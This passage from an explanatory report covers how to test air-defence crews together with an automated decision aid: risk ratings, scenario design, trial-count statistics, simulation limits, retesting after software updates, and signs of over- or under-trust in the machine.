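The training data tree also has a branch for attacking something harmless. Cruz and colleagues thought this might not be a safety problem in itself and worried mainly about enemy retaliation. That view is far too narrow for a battery near an airport, which needs a separate tree with shooting down an airliner at the top.

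The risk ratings need care as well. They are the team's judgement, and the lists contradict each other in places, with the failure to give a timely recommendation appearing as both low and high risk. The team also averaged the ratings within each scenario. The trust deficit scenario came out as "moderate" although five of its 15 failures were high risk and the missile may carry a nuclear warhead. An average is misleading when any single hazard is enough to cause the accident. If four independent hazards each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is

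1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

The team wants the aid and the crew to follow the same up-to-date procedures so that they disagree less often. This mitigation could also weaken a safeguard, because if a procedure is wrong, the aid and the crew will agree on the wrong response. Some disagreements are useful warnings, and a test should check whether the crew can recognise them.

### Testing the crew and the machine together

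Testers should run the aid alone, the crew alone and the two together on comparable scenarios, because good separate results don't guarantee a good combined one. They should write down the pass mark before the first run and keep live launchers disconnected. A two-hour session might look like this:

| Minute | Event | What testers record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airliners and returning friendly jets, with correct advice | Unnecessary challenges and time spent on each track |
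| 25 | The link to a neighbouring battery fails without an alarm | How long the crew takes to notice, and whom it tells |
| 40 | The aid labels a friendly jet with a dead transponder "hostile" | Which evidence the crew checks, and whether it holds fire |
| 60 | A real missile attack, with correct advice | Whether the crew still acts in time |
| 80 | The aid shuts down during the attack | Time to rebuild the air picture, and tracks lost meanwhile |
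| 100 | The aid returns in working order | Whether and when the crew starts using it again |

Harmless traffic should greatly outnumber attackers in training and test scenarios, as it does in reality. If most of the aircraft are attackers, a crew that fires at everything will look excellent. The traffic should include harmless aircraft that could look suspicious, such as a late airliner, an aircraft whose pilot is on the wrong radio frequency, and a damaged jet returning by an unplanned route.

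Some sensor faults should occur together, as they did on the Gettysburg, because a crew that copes with a missing data link may not cope when IFF is also unreliable. The faults should also differ in how they appear. Some can trigger an alarm, while others leave old data on a display that looks normal.

Crews should know what kinds of error the aid makes, but not when a test will include one. After the 2003 Iraq war, the Defense Science Board asked for Patriot scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues warn against just adding that war's accidents to the syllabus, since crews would learn to recognise those events and miss an unfamiliar one. Each surprise should be an example of a wider class. If the class is "a track with no real object behind it", one run could use radar interference and another a duplicate report from a second unit.

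Wrong advice must also be rare in the test. If a third of the recommendations are wrong, any crew will start checking them all, and the test will reveal little about how a crew behaves on a quiet night when the aid has been right for weeks. Testing many crews with one or two errors per session is more realistic than giving one crew 20 errors.

Testers need to measure the handover to manual work separately, because a crew that performs well by hand from the start may struggle when it takes over halfway through an attack. They can have one group of crews work manually from the start, switch off the aid for another group partway through the same scenario, and compare how the two groups perform just after the switch. The difference shows how much the handover itself reduces performance.

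After the session, the crew should learn which errors the testers inserted and which the machine made on its own. Otherwise an inserted error could teach the crew to distrust a function that works well. An expert should also review the reasons for each decision, including the correct ones, since a crew can hold fire on a friendly jet for a bad reason.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a crew and its machine go through 300 trials, each with a friendly aircraft they might engage, and never fire at one. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate of wrongful engagement were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but no more. In general, the number of clean trials (n) needed to show that the rate is below p follows from

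(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 20,500 (Patriot's rate per friendly flight in 2003) | About 61,400 |

If one trial ends in a wrongful engagement, testers need about 475 trials instead of 300 to show that the rate of such engagements is below 1%. They also can't discard a failed series and start again until they get a clean one, unless they have fixed the cause of the failure.

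The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and ten trials with the same crew are not. A crew that misunderstands IFF will probably make the same mistake each time. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of trials to an effective number:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials per crew and r measures how alike one crew's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different crews' results) to 1 (identical). If 30 crews complete ten trials each and r is 0.1, the 300 trials give as much information as about 158 independent ones, and a clean result rules out only rates above roughly 1.9%. If r is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 5.5%. Adding crews is therefore better than adding trials per crew.

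Patriot's testing before 2003 fell far short of these numbers. Razin and Alexander describe a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Five hundred simulated flights without a wrongful engagement would have ruled out only rates above 0.6%, or about 245 wrongful engagements in 41,000 friendly flights if every flight carried the same risk. Many of the real flights also had features that the tests lacked.

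Few organisations can run 30,000 trials with crews, but they can test the software and the crews separately. They can replay recorded tracks through the software thousands of times without a crew to measure how often it recommends firing at a friendly aircraft. They can then insert such errors into crew sessions and measure how many the crews stop. If the software errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases and crews stop at least 90% of the errors, fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases will end in an uncaught error. Showing both with 95% confidence overall would take about 3,700 replays without an error and 36 inserted errors, all of them caught. Giving one error each to 36 crews would keep the trials independent.

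The shortcut works only if the inserted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and the crews are no more alert than usual. The worse the classifier, the larger the share of its errors crews must catch. If the software wrongly flags 1% of friendly aircraft, crews would have to stop 99% of those errors to reach the same target, and to prove they can, they would have to catch about 300 inserted errors in a row.

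### What simulation can add

Simulators let testers repeat an event exactly, change one detail at a time and stage attacks that would be impossible or deadly with real aircraft. They are the only practical way to expose many crews to rare failures. Testers can also run the same scenario with the machine needing the crew's consent to act, with the machine acting unless the crew vetoes it, and with the aid switched off.

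But as Hawley and colleagues note, citing the engineer Jens Rasmussen, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody knows about. The interference between radars that created a false missile in 2003 would not appear in a simulator that modelled each radar separately. The error rate from thirty thousand simulated trials therefore applies only to the simulator, and the real rate may be much higher. And if all the trials draw on 200 recorded flight paths, they amount to little more than 200 trials for any error that depends on the path.

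Crews behave differently in simulators. They know that an attack is likely, that the session will end soon and that nobody will die. This probably makes them more alert than on an ordinary shift, and it may make them either more or less willing to fire than they would be in war.

Live flights can show how far to trust the simulator. Testers can use it to predict how the software will classify the next 50 flights and how long the crew will take, then compare the predictions with what happens. Mismatches show where the simulator needs work. Units can also run new software silently alongside the current version, with no link to the launchers, and record every disagreement between the two versions. In peacetime this exposes the new software to thousands of real friendly and civilian aircraft, but very few real attackers.

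### Retesting after an update

New software can change how the crew should act even when the screen looks the same. Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American investigators' finding that pilots on those two flights and a third did not respond as Boeing's hazard analysis had assumed. Testing the software alone could not have revealed that Boeing was wrong about how pilots would respond.

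Retesting everything after each change is rarely possible. If the training data changes every month, as Cruz and colleagues recommend, even 300 crew trials per update would mean 3,600 a year. A less demanding rule is to run the same large set of recorded tracks through the old and new versions and list every track whose label, priority or recommended response has changed. Crews then retest the affected situations. Until they pass, the battery can require consent for the types of track involved. The set should include every past accident and near miss, to catch old faults that return, and recent recordings that the developers have never seen.

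Official US requirements leave much of this to the people in charge of each test. Razin and Alexander, one of whom worked in the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote in March 2024 that the office's plan identified a need for adequate ways to assess AI-enabled systems. They argue that testers cannot assess trust apart from the users or in a single test. They also warn that manufacturers have an interest in maximising trust rather than calibrating it.

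Comparing the old and new software also offers a practical way to define the "material change" that would justify a new safety review under the September 2026 order on drone defences. A change could count as material if it makes the software label even one more friendly aircraft "hostile", because that creates new risk.

### Signs that a crew trusts its machine too much or too little

Supervisors can watch for the signs below in exercises and daily work. The signs show how much a crew relies on its machine, but reliance can have causes other than trust, so each sign is listed with another explanation to rule out. A crew can trust its machine too much with aircraft and too little with missiles, so separate records for each type of track are useful.

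| Possible over-trust | Check first whether |
|---|---|
| The crew accepts wrong advice about as often as right advice | The display gave it any way to tell them apart |
| It approves faster than anyone could read the evidence | It had already studied the track before the advice appeared |
| Asked why a track is hostile, it can only repeat the label | Higher headquarters assigned the identity |
| It cannot say which mode the system is in or what it will do next | The mode is hard to see on the console |
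| It works in the same way after an IFF test fails | Anyone told it about the failure |
| Nobody has questioned a recommendation for weeks | Every recommendation was in fact right |
| Its manual scores fall while its scores with the aid stay high | The manual scenarios have become harder |

| Possible under-trust | Check first whether |
|---|---|
| The crew rejects good advice and does worse than the aid alone | The advice conflicted with its written procedures |
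| It rechecks reliable labels while more doubtful tracks wait | A recent fault gave it reason to |
| It still avoids a function long after engineers have fixed it | Anyone showed it evidence that the repair worked |
| It switches to manual when it is already overloaded | Its orders required manual operation |
| It loses confidence in every function after one visible error | The functions share the faulty sensor or software |
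| It fires again after reliable reports of a kill | The commander ordered two shots at every target |
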